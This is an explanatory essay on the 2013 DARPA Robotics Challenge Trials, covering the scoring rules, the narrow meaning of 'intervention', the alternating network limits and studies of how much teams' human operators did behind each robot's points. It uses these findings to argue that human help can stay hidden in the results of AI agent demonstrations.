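# Human control behind the scores of the 2013 DARPA Robotics Challenge Trials, and what it teaches about auditing AI agent demonstrations

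## What DARPA wanted from its robots in 2012 and 2013

The DARPA Robotics Challenge was a competition for disaster-response robots. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the United States Department of Defense, ran it from 2012 to 2015. The first round with physical robots, known as the Trials, took place on 20 and 21 December 2013 at a motor-racing track in Homestead, Florida. Sixteen teams entered robots in eight tasks, including opening doors, climbing a ladder and closing valves, while the teams' operators worked out of sight in the track's garages. DARPA wanted the programme to advance autonomy, a robot's ability to perceive and decide for itself, but a robot earned the same points for closing a valve whether it planned its own movements or its operators moved it joint by joint.

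DARPA's rules allowed this kind of remote control, and DARPA never certified any task as autonomous. But someone who saw only the points could not tell the two robots apart.

The same question of who did the work now comes up with AI agents, which are AI models that take a series of actions with tools, such as running code or using websites, to reach a goal. If a person gave an agent hints, approved its steps or corrected it halfway, the finished work may look the same as it would have without the help.

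### Fukushima and the three stages

The programme grew out of the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011. DARPA's notice of 16 December 2013, *DRC Trials 2013 Countdown*, traced the agency's motive to a single valve. Lethal radiation kept workers from going in to open it and vent hydrogen, which later exploded. *The DARPA Robotics Challenge* (2013), by Pratt and Manzo, recalled that many people in Japan, who knew of their country's work on humanoid robots, had asked "Can't robots help us?" Pratt, who managed the programme, and Manzo answered that robots could not, "at least not then".

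In the slides for a talk, *DARPA Robotics Challenge From Trials to Finals*, Pratt (2014) quoted a magazine's reconstruction of the accident, which found points in the first 24 hours where small differences would have stopped events from getting out of control. Turning one valve might have mattered a great deal, but the robots of the time were poorly suited to help. DARPA wrote on the challenge's website that most of them worked in factories and laboratories, did simple repetitive jobs, or served as "mechanical stand-ins for humans who must direct their every move".

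DARPA set out to change this in three stages. In June 2013, software teams guided a simulated robot as it drove a vehicle, walked over rough ground and connected a hose. Twenty-six teams from eight countries took part, as Pellerin (2013) reported in *Eight Teams Earn DARPA Funds for 2014 Robotics Finals*. DARPA had planned to lend a humanoid robot to each of up to six of the best teams, so that a group good at software could compete without building a machine. The Trials followed in December, with eight separate tasks and one 30-minute attempt at each. The Finals, in Pomona, California, in June 2015, joined the tasks into one continuous course, with a $2 million prize for the winner.

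### Closing a valve in three ways

The valve task also illustrates what the competing kinds of control mean in practice. DARPA (2012) described the task in its notice inviting teams to apply for funding. The robot would face several pipes and valves. One pipe would leak, with visible smoke and an audible hiss. A person would need two hands to close the one valve near the leak.

Teleoperation is control of a machine from a distance by a person who chooses its movements, down to single joints or footsteps. Here the operator watches pictures from the robot's cameras, notices the smoke and picks out the valve. The operator decides where the robot should stand and sends it there, perhaps one footstep at a time, then commands the shoulder, elbow, wrist and fingers, pausing after each command to look at a new picture. The robot's software may help with the movement (the humanoid that DARPA supplied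 came with routines for balancing and walking), but the operator does the perceiving and deciding. Some teams at the Trials tried to work roughly like this. Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, compared their robots to radio-controlled manipulators in Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA's Robotics Challenge* (2015).

In supervised autonomy, a person gives a goal, and the machine works out and carries out the movements. DARPA also called this task-level autonomy and gave the command "Open the door" as its example. For the valve, the operator looks at the scene, decides that the valve should be shut and sends "Close the valve". The robot then has to find the wheel in its sensor data, choose where to stand and how to grip, apply enough force and judge when the wheel has stopped turning. The operator watches and can step in. The operator can also do part of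 the perception by marking the right wheel on a screen, or leave that to the robot with a command such as "Close whichever valve feeds the leak".

A fully autonomous robot completes the task with no human input after the start. It enters the room, detects the leak, links it to the nearby valve, decides to close the valve, closes it and checks that the smoke has stopped. People learn about the leak only after the robot has stopped it.

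In all three cases the motors turn the wheel and the valve ends up closed, so no one could tell them apart from a photograph of the result. They differ in what the robot and operator send each other, and in the decisions behind those exchanges.

DARPA described task-level autonomy as "the opposite of tele-operation", but in practice the teams' methods ranged between the two. Seth Teller of the MIT team told Communications of the ACM that at the Trials his robot had needed separate commands to locate a drill, walk to the table and grab the drill. Some months later, a single command did all three. With the earlier method, the operator did not have to move joints one at a time but still had to put the steps in order. DARPA did not insist that applicants use the most autonomous methods either. Its programme page, *Innovation in Human-supervised Robotic Technology*, described a robot from NASA's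 Jet Propulsion Laboratory, one of the designs the agency funded, as working "under supervised teleoperation".

### The driverless races of 2004 and 2005

DARPA had already run a contest in which finishing proved autonomy: the Grand Challenge, a race across the desert. DARPA later reported to Congress that in 2003 it had decided to use its power to award prizes to speed up the development of autonomous ground vehicles. Congress had asked only for "unmanned remotely controlled technology" in the mandate DARPA cited. In the rules for the first race, DARPA gave the purpose as "the autonomous operation of unmanned ground combat vehicles", and the agency itself provided and operated the emergency stop for every team.

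No vehicle finished the first race, in 2004, and the best got stuck on a rock after about 7.5 miles, according to R&D World. DARPA held a second race in October 2005. Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally* recounts that five of the 23 vehicles completed the 132-mile course through the Mojave Desert. The rules prohibited remote control, so every vehicle that finished had driven itself.

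The Robotics Challenge could not easily copy that arrangement. Pratt and Manzo explained that DARPA paid some teams' development costs because disaster robotics had no existing technology to start from, whereas the Grand Challenge had the automobile. This probably also explains why DARPA tolerated so much human control. A car could already cross a desert with a person steering it, but in 2012 it was unclear whether a robot could get out of a car or climb a ladder even with the best operator. Banning operators might have produced two days of zero scores and taught the engineers little about robot arms and legs.

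DARPA compared the robots to the driverless vehicles in its earlier Grand Challenge, hoping that the robots would improve between the Trials and the Finals as the vehicles had between their two races. A spectator who remembered the Grand Challenge might well have wrongly assumed that the robots in Florida also operated without human control.

### What DARPA asked for

DARPA's goal from the start was supervised autonomy. Its 2012 notice gave practical reasons: people without robotics training should be able to run the robots, operators should have less to do, and the robots should stay useful over a slow, delayed or intermittent link. The last reason matters most for the valve task. An operator who moves the robot's wrist by watching video works slowly when the picture is late and cannot work when it doesn't arrive, while a robot that can carry out the command "Close the valve" by itself can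 continue.

Under the same notice, every event would have a human operator, and teams could choose how autonomous to make their robots, but DARPA meant to reward those who needed less control. It reasoned that the operator of a highly autonomous robot would send a few high-level commands, while the operator of a less autonomous one would send many low-level commands and need more sensor data in return. The amount of data on the link would therefore give some indication of how much the operator was doing. If two systems performed equally well, the scoring would favour the one with the lower data rate.

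DARPA's draft *Virtual Robotics Challenge Rules* (2012) set out how the simulated round would be scored. Each team would do five runs of each task, every run with a different layout and different communications settings, and the best four would count. Teams would be ranked first by how much of the task the robot completed. Judges would break ties by counting the bits sent in either direction between the operators' side and the computer running the robot's own software, and the smaller total would win. Time would matter only if teams were still tied. DARPA justified counting bits by calling communications a scarce resource and "a surrogate for 'autonomy'".

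The data count was a rough measure of autonomy. It included images sent to the operator as well as commands sent to the robot, so an operator who chose high-resolution images would make a robot look less autonomous than it was. A team with good compression could make its robot look more autonomous without improving the robot at all. And because the count only broke ties, a team that steered every movement and finished would still beat a team whose robot worked alone and fell short. Still, the count was measured on the link itself and gave some indication of how much of the work the operator did, while the points at the Trials came with no such measurement.

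By December 2013 DARPA was putting more emphasis on restricting data than on counting it. In a notice issued four days before the Trials, the agency wrote that it sought to determine the robots' "ability to act semi-autonomously, instead of through tele-operation". It would do this by "deliberately varying communications speeds" between robots and operators. The tasks would also test "autonomous perception" and "autonomous decision-making", alongside mobility, dexterity and strength.

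This approach works if the link is bad enough to make a team that steers every joint run out of time, but not a team with a more capable robot. The score then reflects autonomy without anyone having to measure it. If a patient operator can still finish within 30 minutes, however, a high score reflects the quality of both the robot and its operators, in unknown proportions.

DARPA's planning documents contain the same gap. A table in the 2012 notice showed the capabilities that each task might require. It marked autonomous perception for all eight tasks and autonomous decision-making for four, including the valve task. Pratt's August 2014 slides had a similar table of each "capability exercised", which again marked both for the valve task. The marks are fair for a robot under supervised autonomy, but a teleoperated robot could close the same valve without exercising either capability, because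 the operator would have found the valve and chosen the movements.

Elsewhere DARPA made more modest claims about what the Trials would establish. The challenge's website listed partial autonomy in decision-making as one of four capabilities DARPA wanted, and said the Trials would test all four "but primarily mobility, manipulation, and dexterity". DARPA left the full test of autonomy until the Finals, by which time it hoped that robots could carry out simple commands such as "Close the valve" by themselves. Even then people would choose which tasks to string together, so DARPA was never aiming for full autonomy. Pratt said the robots of 2013 walked and grasped like one-year-old children but were "much farther behind that in brainpower". Adam Jacoff of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, who led the design of the tasks, wanted the Trials to guide further development by sending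 teams home "with checklists of what they can work on for the Finals".

DARPA wrote in *DRC Trials 2013*, a notice published during the event, that miles of fibre-optic cable let the operators "work remotely and test their robot's ability to act autonomously". The plan included both remote control and autonomy, but the points did not show whether a robot had closed a given valve autonomously or under remote control. Pratt's later rule change suggests that he saw the problem. According to Robohub's *DARPA announces new challenges, teams and research goals for the DRC's finale*, he changed the rules for the Finals to make teams rely less on remote control of individual joints and motions.

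## How the Trials were scored, and what the score left out

A robot at the Trials could earn four points on each of the eight tasks, 32 in all. Three of the four points were for completing parts of the task within 30 minutes. The fourth was a bonus for completing all three parts without an "intervention", a word that had a much narrower meaning in the rules than in everyday English.

### Three points and a bonus

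Kohlbrecher, Romay and colleagues (2014) summarised DARPA's rules in *Human-Robot Teaming for Rescue Missions*, which describes the runs of their own Team ViGIR, a group of American and German engineers. In the valve task, a robot earned one point for turning a lever 90 degrees, one for turning an 18-inch wheel all the way round and one for doing the same with a 9-inch wheel. The door task had a door to push, a door to pull and a weighted door to pull, each worth one point. To earn all three points for the hose, a robot had to carry it past a line, touch its coupling to a pipe fitting and then screw it on. The driving task gave only one point for driving the course and two more for climbing out of the vehicle and walking across the finish line.

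A team whose robot fell or got stuck could call for an intervention. The robot then restarted at the beginning of the part it had been working on, so it did not have to repeat the parts it had finished, and the team took an automatic penalty of five minutes. It also lost its chance of the bonus. If *p* is the number of points for completed parts, and *b* is 1 when the robot has earned all three without an intervention and 0 otherwise, the score for a task is

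*p* + *b*

and a team's total is the sum over the eight tasks.

Operators sent commands to their robots throughout these runs, and the rules did not count those commands as interventions. DARPA's later announcement of the Finals shows that the term referred to physical intervention. DARPA wrote that people would no longer be allowed to "physically intervene" when a robot fell or got stuck, and it listed the new limits on communications separately.

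Team ViGIR's attempt at the doors shows how much the rules' meaning of "intervention" differed from the ordinary one. The robot's software could plan footsteps through a doorway, but the doorway was narrow, and noise in the sensor data sometimes made it look blocked. At the Trials the automatic planning failed, so the operator chose the footstep plans by hand. The robot's right hook touched the door frame, and the robot fell. The team called an intervention and tried again, but the robot fell in much the same way, and time ran out before the team scored any points. Most people would say the operator intervened by taking over from the planner, but under the rules the only intervention was the reset after the fall. If the operator's footstep plans had taken the robot through all three doors, the team would have earned four points, and the score would not have shown that the planner had failed.

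The same team earned all four points for the valves. The operator fitted a computer model of each valve to the robot's sensor data, and the software worked out how to move the arm in a circle. The team got the bonus point because nobody had needed to reset the robot. The bonus did not depend on how the operator and the software divided the work.

The score was an incomplete record even of physical help. A robot scored four if it finished the task without a reset and three if it finished with at least one. A robot that fell repeatedly could score two, but so could a slow one that stayed on its feet.

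### What the sixteen teams scored

DARPA (2013) announced the results on 26 December. SCHAFT, a Tokyo company that Google had recently bought, won with 27 points. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) came second with 20, Carnegie Mellon University's Tartan Rescue third with 18 and MIT fourth with 16. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's RoboSimian scored 14, TRACLabs and Worcester Polytechnic Institute 11 each, and Lockheed Martin's Team Trooper 9. *DARPA Trials 2013* (Hetherington, 2013) gives the full list, which adds three teams with 8 points, two with 3 and three with none, including the team from NASA's Johnson Space Center. The average score was a little under 10 out of 32.

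DARPA had expected lower scores. Before the event, it allowed half an hour per task because the robots were at such an early stage, and it warned that not every team would finish every task. At the closing ceremony, Pratt recalled having said that he "would be thrilled if even one team scored half the points available", and four teams had done so.

A team's total score gives less information than its eight task scores. SCHAFT's 27 points could have come from finishing three tasks without an intervention and five with one, or from finishing six without an intervention and earning a total of three points on the other two.

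At the ceremony Pratt praised the "hardware and software approaches" that the teams had demonstrated. A picture caption on DARPA's website also included the operator's interface, describing eight tasks that "tested robot hardware, software, and operator control interface". The DRC-Hubo team likewise treated its human operators as part of the system being scored when it prepared for the valve task. *From Autonomy to Cooperative Traded Control of Humanoid Manipulation Tasks* (Phillips-Grafflin, Suay and colleagues, 2015) describes practice runs that the team scored by DARPA's criteria and also used to train its operators. This makes sense for a team that wants points, since a better operator and a better planner both raise the score.

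The points also determined which teams could get funding, as the eight highest scorers became eligible for up to $1 million each to prepare for the Finals. Trooper, in eighth place, finished one point ahead of the next three teams, which DARPA added to the list of finalists when SCHAFT chose to fund itself in March 2014. Losing a bonus to a fall could therefore have cost a team a great deal of funding, while using autonomous software earned nothing unless it made the run faster or safer. A spectator who had visited some of the teams wrote on Reddit that they had autonomous software but were playing for funding and wanted to limit their risks, so at least some "had a human checking the output of the autonomous system" before it went to the robot. This is one visitor's impression, but it fits the incentives.

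### Good minutes and bad minutes

What DARPA did have, in place of a measure of autonomy, was a bad connection. Szabó, Rácz and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effects of the Variations in Network Characteristics*, describe the equipment. DARPA put a network emulator, a device that imitates a poor link, between each team's control computers and the computer that served as the robot's brain. Every 60 seconds it switched between two settings:

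| | Data rate, each way | Added delay, each way |
|---|---|---|
| Good minute | 1 megabit per second | 50 milliseconds |
| Bad minute | 100 kilobits per second | 500 milliseconds |

Published figures for the link differ. Holly Yanco and colleagues, who studied the teams' operators at the Trials, give 1 megabyte per second for the good minutes and 1 kilobyte per second for the bad ones. A byte is eight bits, so those rates are eight times faster than the table's for the good minutes and about twelve times slower for the bad ones. The table is very probably right. Kohlbrecher and colleagues, who had to build software for the link, give the same rates and delays as the table. Phillips-Grafflin and colleagues, citing DARPA's rules, also give the table's rates, but with delays of 100 to 1,000 milliseconds, which match if they are round-trip delays. Pratt told *Communications of the ACM* that the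 bad minutes had a rate of 100 kilobits per second and a delay of 500 milliseconds (*Robots Compete in Disaster Scenarios*).

The bad minutes slowed an operator who guided the robot step by step, but they would barely slow a robot that closed the valve by itself. Suppose the operator moves the robot's wrist, waits for a new picture and then decides on the next movement, and each picture is 50 kilobytes, or 400,000 bits. In a good minute, a picture takes 0.4 seconds to cross the link, and the delays in the two directions add 0.1 seconds. In a bad minute, it takes four seconds, plus one second of delay. The operator can therefore look about 120 times in the good minute and 12 times in the bad one.

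Commands, however, take much less data than pictures. The Atlas, the humanoid that DARPA supplied to several teams, has 28 powered joints. Specifying a full posture, with a 32-bit angle for each joint, takes 896 bits. Ignoring network overhead, the link could carry more than a hundred such postures every second in a bad minute, far more than anyone could compose. So the limit restricted what operators could see but hardly restricted how they could move the robot. An operator could study the scene in a good minute and keep steering through the bad one, checking the result less often.

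Teams could also make the pictures smaller. Kohlbrecher and colleagues sent their operators a coarse image of the whole scene and let them request a sharp view of one part, such as the handle of a drill. They compressed most of the other data too. A team that did this well could keep a human in charge of every step despite the limit.

Yanco and colleagues found that the highest-ranked team in their study always kept its traffic below the data rate allowed in the bad minutes. The repeated cuts in the data rate therefore did not affect it, although the longer delay would still have applied. Its traffic could have been low because the robot was capable or because the operators got by on a few small pictures.

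MIT's Seth Teller told Communications of the ACM that SCHAFT, the winning team, had "a very skilled puppeteering operator", meaning one who teleoperated the robot in real time. He said the operator made good use of the robot's precise movements and of a camera in the palm of its hand. Teller was a competitor, and he also praised SCHAFT's machine, but if he was right, the winning team used the kind of control that the bad minutes were meant to discourage. Pratt said in the same article that teams in the top half had made "substantial progress" even in the bad minutes, and had coped better than DARPA expected. This suggests that the link was not bad enough to separate autonomous robots from well-operated ones.

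Some teams lost time on the link for reasons unrelated to autonomy. According to Szabó and colleagues, informal feedback suggested that several teams had not realised that data piles up when the rate is limited, and were surprised by the networking software in their own operating systems. Packets could also arrive out of order when the emulator switched settings. A team that sent too much in a bad minute had to wait for the backlog to clear, however well its robot could plan. A low score could therefore come from poor networking or from a robot that needed constant help.

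### The data budget of June 2013

Six months earlier, in the simulated round, DARPA had limited how much data could be transmitted. Its draft rules had proposed breaking ties by counting transmitted bits, so a robot that examined its surroundings in detail but did not send the results would have added nothing to the count. By the time of the event, each run also had a fixed data allowance, from 900 megabits down to 60, and a round-trip delay of half a second, according to the press release quoted in Robohub's *DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge results* (2013).

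This limit was much stricter than the one in Florida. Thirty minutes of alternating good and bad minutes at the Trials added up to 990 megabits in each direction, more than the most generous allowance in the simulation. Spread over half an hour, 60 megabits comes to about 33 kilobits per second, a third of the rate in a bad minute. Every picture in the simulation also reduced the data left for the rest of the run, while operators in Florida got a fresh supply each minute.

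Teams still earned points by completing tasks. Kohlbrecher, Conner and colleagues (2013), in *Overview of Team ViGIR's Approach to the Virtual Robotics Challenge*, report that each of the three tasks had five runs, and that a team could earn up to four points per run, depending on how much of the task the robot completed. In their results all five runs counted, although the draft had proposed counting only the best four. IHMC won with 52 out of a possible 60 points. The next eight teams scored 39, 34, 30, 29, 27, 25, 24 and 23. No two of these nine teams tied, so a tie-break based on data would not have changed their order.

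Team ViGIR came sixth, never exceeded its data allowance, and owed some of its best runs to a human decision. The walking software supplied to the teams could not get the simulated robot through a mud pit. The team had prepared a crawling motion, so its operators sat the robot down and had it crawl backwards for the rest of the course. This earned 18 of the 20 points for walking over rough ground. The command to crawl probably took very few bits, far fewer than a single picture, yet it mattered more than anything else the operators sent. A data budget can limit how much operators send to a robot, but it does not measure how much of the thinking they do.

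### Three invented runs at the valves

Suppose three teams attempt the valve task at the Trials. In the first team's garage, several operators share the work. One studies the pictures, another chooses where the robot should stand, and a third sets its joint angles for each movement. They turn the last wheel in the 29th minute, without the robot falling.

The second team's only operator sends one command, "Close the three valves", and then watches. The robot finds the valves, walks to each and turns it.

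The third robot needs no commands after the start. It searches the area, works out which valves are open and closes two of them. On the way to the third, it trips on a hose and falls. Its team calls an intervention and takes the five-minute penalty. People set the robot back at the start of the last part, and it closes the third valve by itself with time to spare.

| Run | Who chose the movements | Commands from operators | Resets | Points |
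|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Operators | Hundreds | 0 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Second | Robot | One | 0 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Third | Robot | None | 1 | 3 + 0 = 3 |

The first two runs get the same score even though the operator and robot divide the work in opposite ways, and the most autonomous robot scores lowest. This may still be fair. A robot that falls over in a radioactive building may stay there, so DARPA had good reason to reward staying upright. But anyone who treats the fourth point as a sign of autonomy would wrongly rank the first robot as more autonomous than the third.

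Finishing times would not solve this problem. DARPA used speed as well as points to name the best team in each task, but working alone can make a robot faster or slower. It can save the time an operator spends looking at pictures, or take several minutes to plan a reach that a practised operator would make in one. A separate count of commands would distinguish the first run from the second, though some commands matter far more than others, as the crawling robot shows.

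### From "no intervention" to "no human intervention"

News reports described the bonus in more familiar words. The technology site Hackaday wrote that a robot would earn the extra point if it completed the entire task "with no human intervention", and International Business Times' *DARPA Robotics Challenge 2013* described a point for completing a whole task "without human intervention".

Both articles were correct in a sense, since the people who reset a fallen robot are human. But "intervention" was a technical term in the rules, and neither article explained it. Adding "human" makes the phrase sound like a description of a robot working alone, so a reader would take each of SCHAFT's fours as a task completed without help from a person, when the company's operator could have been directing the robot throughout. Hackaday also presented deliberately degraded communications as new for the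 Finals, which gave its readers less reason to suspect that operators were sending commands at the Trials. International Business Times did mention an "MIT-controlled" robot, which an attentive reader might have noticed, although "controlled" could also mean that MIT had written the software.

DARPA's preview of the course obscured the operators' role in two tasks. DARPA wrote that the robots "must figure out how to align and move themselves" in the door task and must determine which valves were open in the valve task, but the rules allowed an operator to do both. The preview was clearer about driving. There, DARPA wrote that the operators "must direct the robots" and that the task required the most interaction between robots and people.

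At least one reader initially misread the rules. *The Darpa Robotics Challenge – Just RC-controlled toys?*, a post published on the a9t9 blog soon after the event, describes the mistake. The blogger wanted to know how autonomous the robots had been, and reacted with "Wow" to the phrase "No interventions are allowed" in the task descriptions. Then the blogger noticed that DARPA planned to slow down communications at the Finals, which made no sense if the robots were already working without instructions. The blogger concluded that "intervention" didn't mean communication but physical help, such as putting a drill in the robot's hand, which lost the team its bonus point.

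The blogger next watched DARPA's recordings to find out how much the operators had done. The picture had four panels, three showing the robot and one showing the team's control room. People were obviously communicating with the robots, but the video didn't show whether they were sending goals or steering every movement. The blogger wished it had shown a signal whenever an operator sent a command. After reading comments from people who had followed the event, the blogger decided that the robots were "mostly RC controlled toys" (RC means radio-controlled). The blogger later added the Reddit comment about teams that had autonomous software and checked its output.

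The same person first read too much autonomy into the rules and then, quite possibly, underestimated how autonomous the robots were. Neither the recordings nor the points could show how much the robots had done on their own. DARPA openly showed the operators in its broadcast, and its website stated that they "controlled their robots from a removed location". Its rules never counted a teleoperated task as an autonomous one, but readers could mistake the bonus point for proof that a robot had worked alone.

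## What observers found about the human share

The points and the broadcasts did not show how much the operators had done, but Holly Yanco of the University of Massachusetts Lowell and her colleagues had been watching the control rooms. They published their results in 2015 as *Analysis of Human-Robot Interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Trials*. They worked in pairs, one on the field beside the robot and the other in the control room with the operators. The operators had only the robot's sensors to go by, as DARPA noted on its website, so the observer on the field could see things they could not.

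Eight teams took part in the study. Yanco and colleagues counted fifteen competing teams, while DARPA counted sixteen. The observers covered 43 runs, each by one team at one task. They sorted the teams' control methods into six types and grouped those by whether they required high, medium or low interaction between operator and robot. Setting the angles of single joints takes a great deal of interaction, while giving the robot a destination and letting its software plan the walk takes little.

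All eight teams could control single joints by hand, and all had scripts, which are movements that people prepare in advance for the robot to replay. Four teams also had software that let the robot walk with little operator input, and five had software that let it handle objects with little input. The average number of people actively operating the robot ranged from 1 to 3.2 across teams.

The observers also recorded 77 critical incidents. Falls and resets accounted for 33 of them, fewer than half.

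Yanco and colleagues established what kinds of control the teams had and how many people were at work, but they did not measure what share of each task a team did with each method. Suppose one team walks its robot to the valve with a single command and then spends twenty minutes nudging the fingers, while another places every footstep by hand and lets the software turn the wheel. The two teams' lists of methods would look much the same.

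### Fewer operators and better results

Among the eight teams, more automation and fewer operators were both associated with better results. This fits DARPA's hopes for the programme, but it doesn't show that a team would have scored higher by automating more or using fewer operators. With only eight teams, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and one unusual team can be enough to produce a correlation that large. The 43 runs aren't independent either, because the same eight robots and crews appear in them repeatedly.

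Cause and effect could also run the other way. A robot that balances well and puts its hand where the software expects needs fewer people to intervene, which leaves its engineers more time to write software. Teams may also add operators when a run is going badly. The teams also differed in money, practice and hardware. MIT received its Atlas on 12 August 2013, four months before the Trials, while other teams were building their own robots.

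The accounts that teams published afterwards give mixed evidence about the human share. *Guided Manipulation Planning at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Trials* (Dellin, Strabala and colleagues, 2014) reports that Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Rescue, which came third, had two to four people operating its robot at once. The extra people saved time because an operator could mark the next piece of wood for the robot to grasp while it was still carrying the previous one away.

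*An Architecture for Online Affordance-based Perception and Whole-body Planning* (Fallon, Kuindersma and colleagues, 2014) reports a comparison closer to an experiment. MIT's team later combined the separate commands for fetching a drill into one autonomous sequence, which took half as long as their earlier, highly interactive method. The same team used the same kind of robot both times, so differences between teams cannot explain the gain. However, this was an early demonstration of one sequence, and the team measured time rather than points.

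Pratt had seen a similar pattern in the simulated round of June 2013. He told readers in IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge Follow-Up* that teams had used a mixture of teleoperation and semi-autonomous operation, and that most of the better teams had been semi-autonomous. Like the correlation at the Trials, this is weak evidence that autonomy helped, because the better teams may have been better at everything.

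### How MIT cut a triangle out of a wall

By MIT's account, its team divided the work finely within a single run of the drilling task. The robot had to pick up a drill, switch it on, cut a triangle out of a wall and knock the piece loose. MIT usually had two people at the controls, a main operator and a second who helped the robot perceive its surroundings. *Communications of the ACM* called the team's approach "assisted perception and assisted planning".

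In the general method, a person roughly marked an object in the sensor data, and software fitted a model to it. The person corrected the fit if necessary and then commanded an action on the object, such as turning a valve. The software worked out how the arms, legs and trunk should move. The engineers deliberately left it to the operator to decide what to do next and to break long plans into shorter ones for the robot to carry out.

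The robot raised its hand around the table in a scripted movement, then reached for the drill along a path planned by software. Damaged wiring kept the hand from closing, and the team lost three minutes. Once the robot held the drill, the operator watched through the camera and steered a metal pointer on the robot's other hand to press the drill's power button. The team's software could have planned this movement, but the robot was not precise enough to hit the button reliably. In practice sessions, the operators had listened for the drill's motor through the robot's microphone. At the Trials, wind and crowd noise drowned out the motor, so they requested a sharp picture of the button instead.

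An operator then clicked on the triangle's three corners. The software planned the whole cut, including where the robot should stand, but the team used this plan mainly to check that the robot would not get stuck halfway. The robot cut in short movements. The operator approved each one before it began and could steer by hand instead at any time. Between movements, the software corrected for drift and moved on to the next side when it estimated that a cut had reached its target, while a person adjusted the position of the triangle. The cutting took eight minutes. The operators then went back to teleoperation to push the triangle out, and the team earned all four points.

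The run used 86 plans for moving the body and arms and four for walking. The robot was moving only 26 per cent of the time, or 35 per cent including walking. Operators spent much of the rest studying the scene, fitting models to objects and checking plans. To a spectator, the robot would have looked slow. One Slashdot commenter, quoted by the a9t9 blogger, thought the robots had stood still 90 per cent of the time and wondered whether their laser scanners were holding them up. MIT's scanner did deliver new data only about once a second, but its operators took far longer than that to think.

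The poor connection hardly changed how the operators worked. Fallon and colleagues found that sending a plan took very little time compared with making and reviewing it. They also thought that a well-built teleoperation system could work at a much lower data rate than their own semi-autonomous one, which had to send the operators enough detail to fit models to objects. If they were right, cutting the data rate could have put the more autonomous teams at a disadvantage.

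### Approval in small steps

Robin Murphy, a specialist in rescue robots, surveyed the teams about their system designs. In *Meta‐analysis of Autonomy at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Trials* (2015), she found that they generally used supervision and simulation to approve the robot's actions in small steps, rather than to rehearse the entire sequence.

In a rehearsal, the operator would watch a simulated robot walk to the valve, grip the wheel, turn it and let go, fix whatever went wrong, and then let the real robot do the whole sequence. With step-by-step approval, the operator previews and approves the reach, waits for the robot to finish it, and then does the same for the grip. The planning software may be identical in both cases. But with a rehearsal, the robot has to detect a slipped grip itself, while step-by-step approval gives a person a chance to notice it during the next pause.

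Murphy suggested that the design process had suffered because the field had no recognised canon of principles for intelligent systems and the teams had too few specialists in artificial intelligence, which may explain part of the pattern. Fallon, of MIT, gave a more mechanical reason in *Bridging the gap between Operator Intent and Robot Execution*, a short paper looking back on the Trials. Commands for complete actions such as "drill the wall" were too high-level for the robot to execute, Fallon wrote, because its joints had friction and play, and small position errors were enough to spoil a grasp.

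The simulated robot used in June had none of these problems. Its joints went exactly where the model predicted, and its sensors had almost no noise. On the real Atlas, MIT's engineers had to calibrate the upper body to reduce the average error in hand position from more than three centimetres to about one. They had also expected the software to track objects and combine small actions into larger ones. Both proved harder than they had thought, so the operators did this work at the Trials, using a complicated interface and following a long list of steps.

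Step-by-step approval could still leave a robot on its own for a while. In MIT's hose run, a fault in the competition network caused long blackouts. The operator approved a set of footsteps towards the hose and received no new sensor data until the robot was standing in front of it, so nobody in the control room could have corrected the robot on the way.

### Seventy-one footsteps

The terrain task, a walk over increasingly awkward piles of concrete blocks, needed more human input than the drilling. In the simulation, MIT's software had typically planned 10 to 15 steps at a time. At the Trials, the operator dragged each footstep into place on a map of the ground, and a second operator checked it. The team divided the robot's 71 footsteps into 27 plans. Most had only two steps, because the robot's estimate of its position drifted by about two centimetres per step, enough for a toe to catch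 the edge of a block.

On average, the operator took 22 seconds to plan two steps and the robot took 23 seconds to walk them, so the robot stood still almost half the time while a person planned. It fell once, possibly because of a badly placed footstep, but after a restart it was one of only three robots to finish the course.

The human share of this run depends on how it is measured. The operators chose all 71 footsteps, so by that measure it was 100 per cent. Measured by time spent waiting for a person, it was about 50 per cent. Measured by who controlled the joints during a step, it was close to zero, because software supplied with the robot moved its legs and kept it balanced. The run was teleoperated, since choosing footsteps counts as teleoperation, but a percentage for the human share would mean little without stating what was measured.

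Some of the human work took place before the clock started. One team in Yanco and colleagues' study had measured the terrain course and planned its route. Fallon and colleagues recall that some teams, when they arrived in Florida, built a model of the whole course with the footsteps already marked, then fitted it to the robot's sensor data as the robot advanced. MIT's operators worked without such a model and thought this had slowed them down.

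A team with a ready-made route needs to send its robot very little during the run. Its robot would look more autonomous than MIT's in a count of commands, even though people had chosen the footsteps in both cases. All the teams benefited from preparation to some extent, since DARPA had published the layouts and teams could practise on copies. Fallon and colleagues concluded that most of the human planning had "been carried out in advance of the competition". Even a complete record of what operators sent during the 30 minutes would not have included that planning.

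### Ten pieces of wood

Dellin and colleagues, engineers on the Tartan Rescue team, used the team's own data to draw a timeline of each of its five manipulation tasks, a kind of record that the official results lacked. The timelines show when operators were annotating objects, when the planner was working, and when the robot, CHIMP, was following a planned path, as opposed to when it was driving or an operator was steering its hand.

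Four people worked at once on the debris task, which involved clearing ten pieces of wood from a doorway. One built a model of the surroundings, one marked the wood and ran the planner, one teleoperated the gripper and one watched over the hardware. For each piece, the software planned the grasp and the lift, an operator previewed the movement, and the teleoperator steered the piece to a rough drop area. The planner took so long to plan the second lift that the team cancelled the planning and lifted the wood by teleoperation. The ninth piece slipped out while the teleoperator was moving it, and CHIMP had to go back for it. The task took 1,749 of the 1,800 seconds allowed.

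In the wall task, by contrast, the operators only supervised after CHIMP had gripped the drill and an operator had marked the triangle. They stepped in once, when they saw that the bit might not have gone deep enough, and had the software plan a deeper cut. CHIMP then completed the planned movement.

Tartan Rescue earned four points each for the debris and wall tasks, although an operator manually steered the wood for part of nearly every cycle in the debris task, while software guided the drill through the entire cut in the wall task. Control also varied within the valve task. CHIMP turned each valve along a planned path, then an operator pulled the gripper away by teleoperation and the team drove the robot to the next valve.

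CHIMP's operators could also move single joints, but Stentz and colleagues (2015), in *CHIMP, the CMU Highly Intelligent Mobile Platform*, describe this as something to use "in a pinch". For most teleoperation, the operators steered a hand or another part of the robot with an ordinary gaming joystick, and the software worked out the joint movements. So although all eight teams in Yanco and colleagues' study had joint-level control, some may have used it routinely and others only as a last resort.

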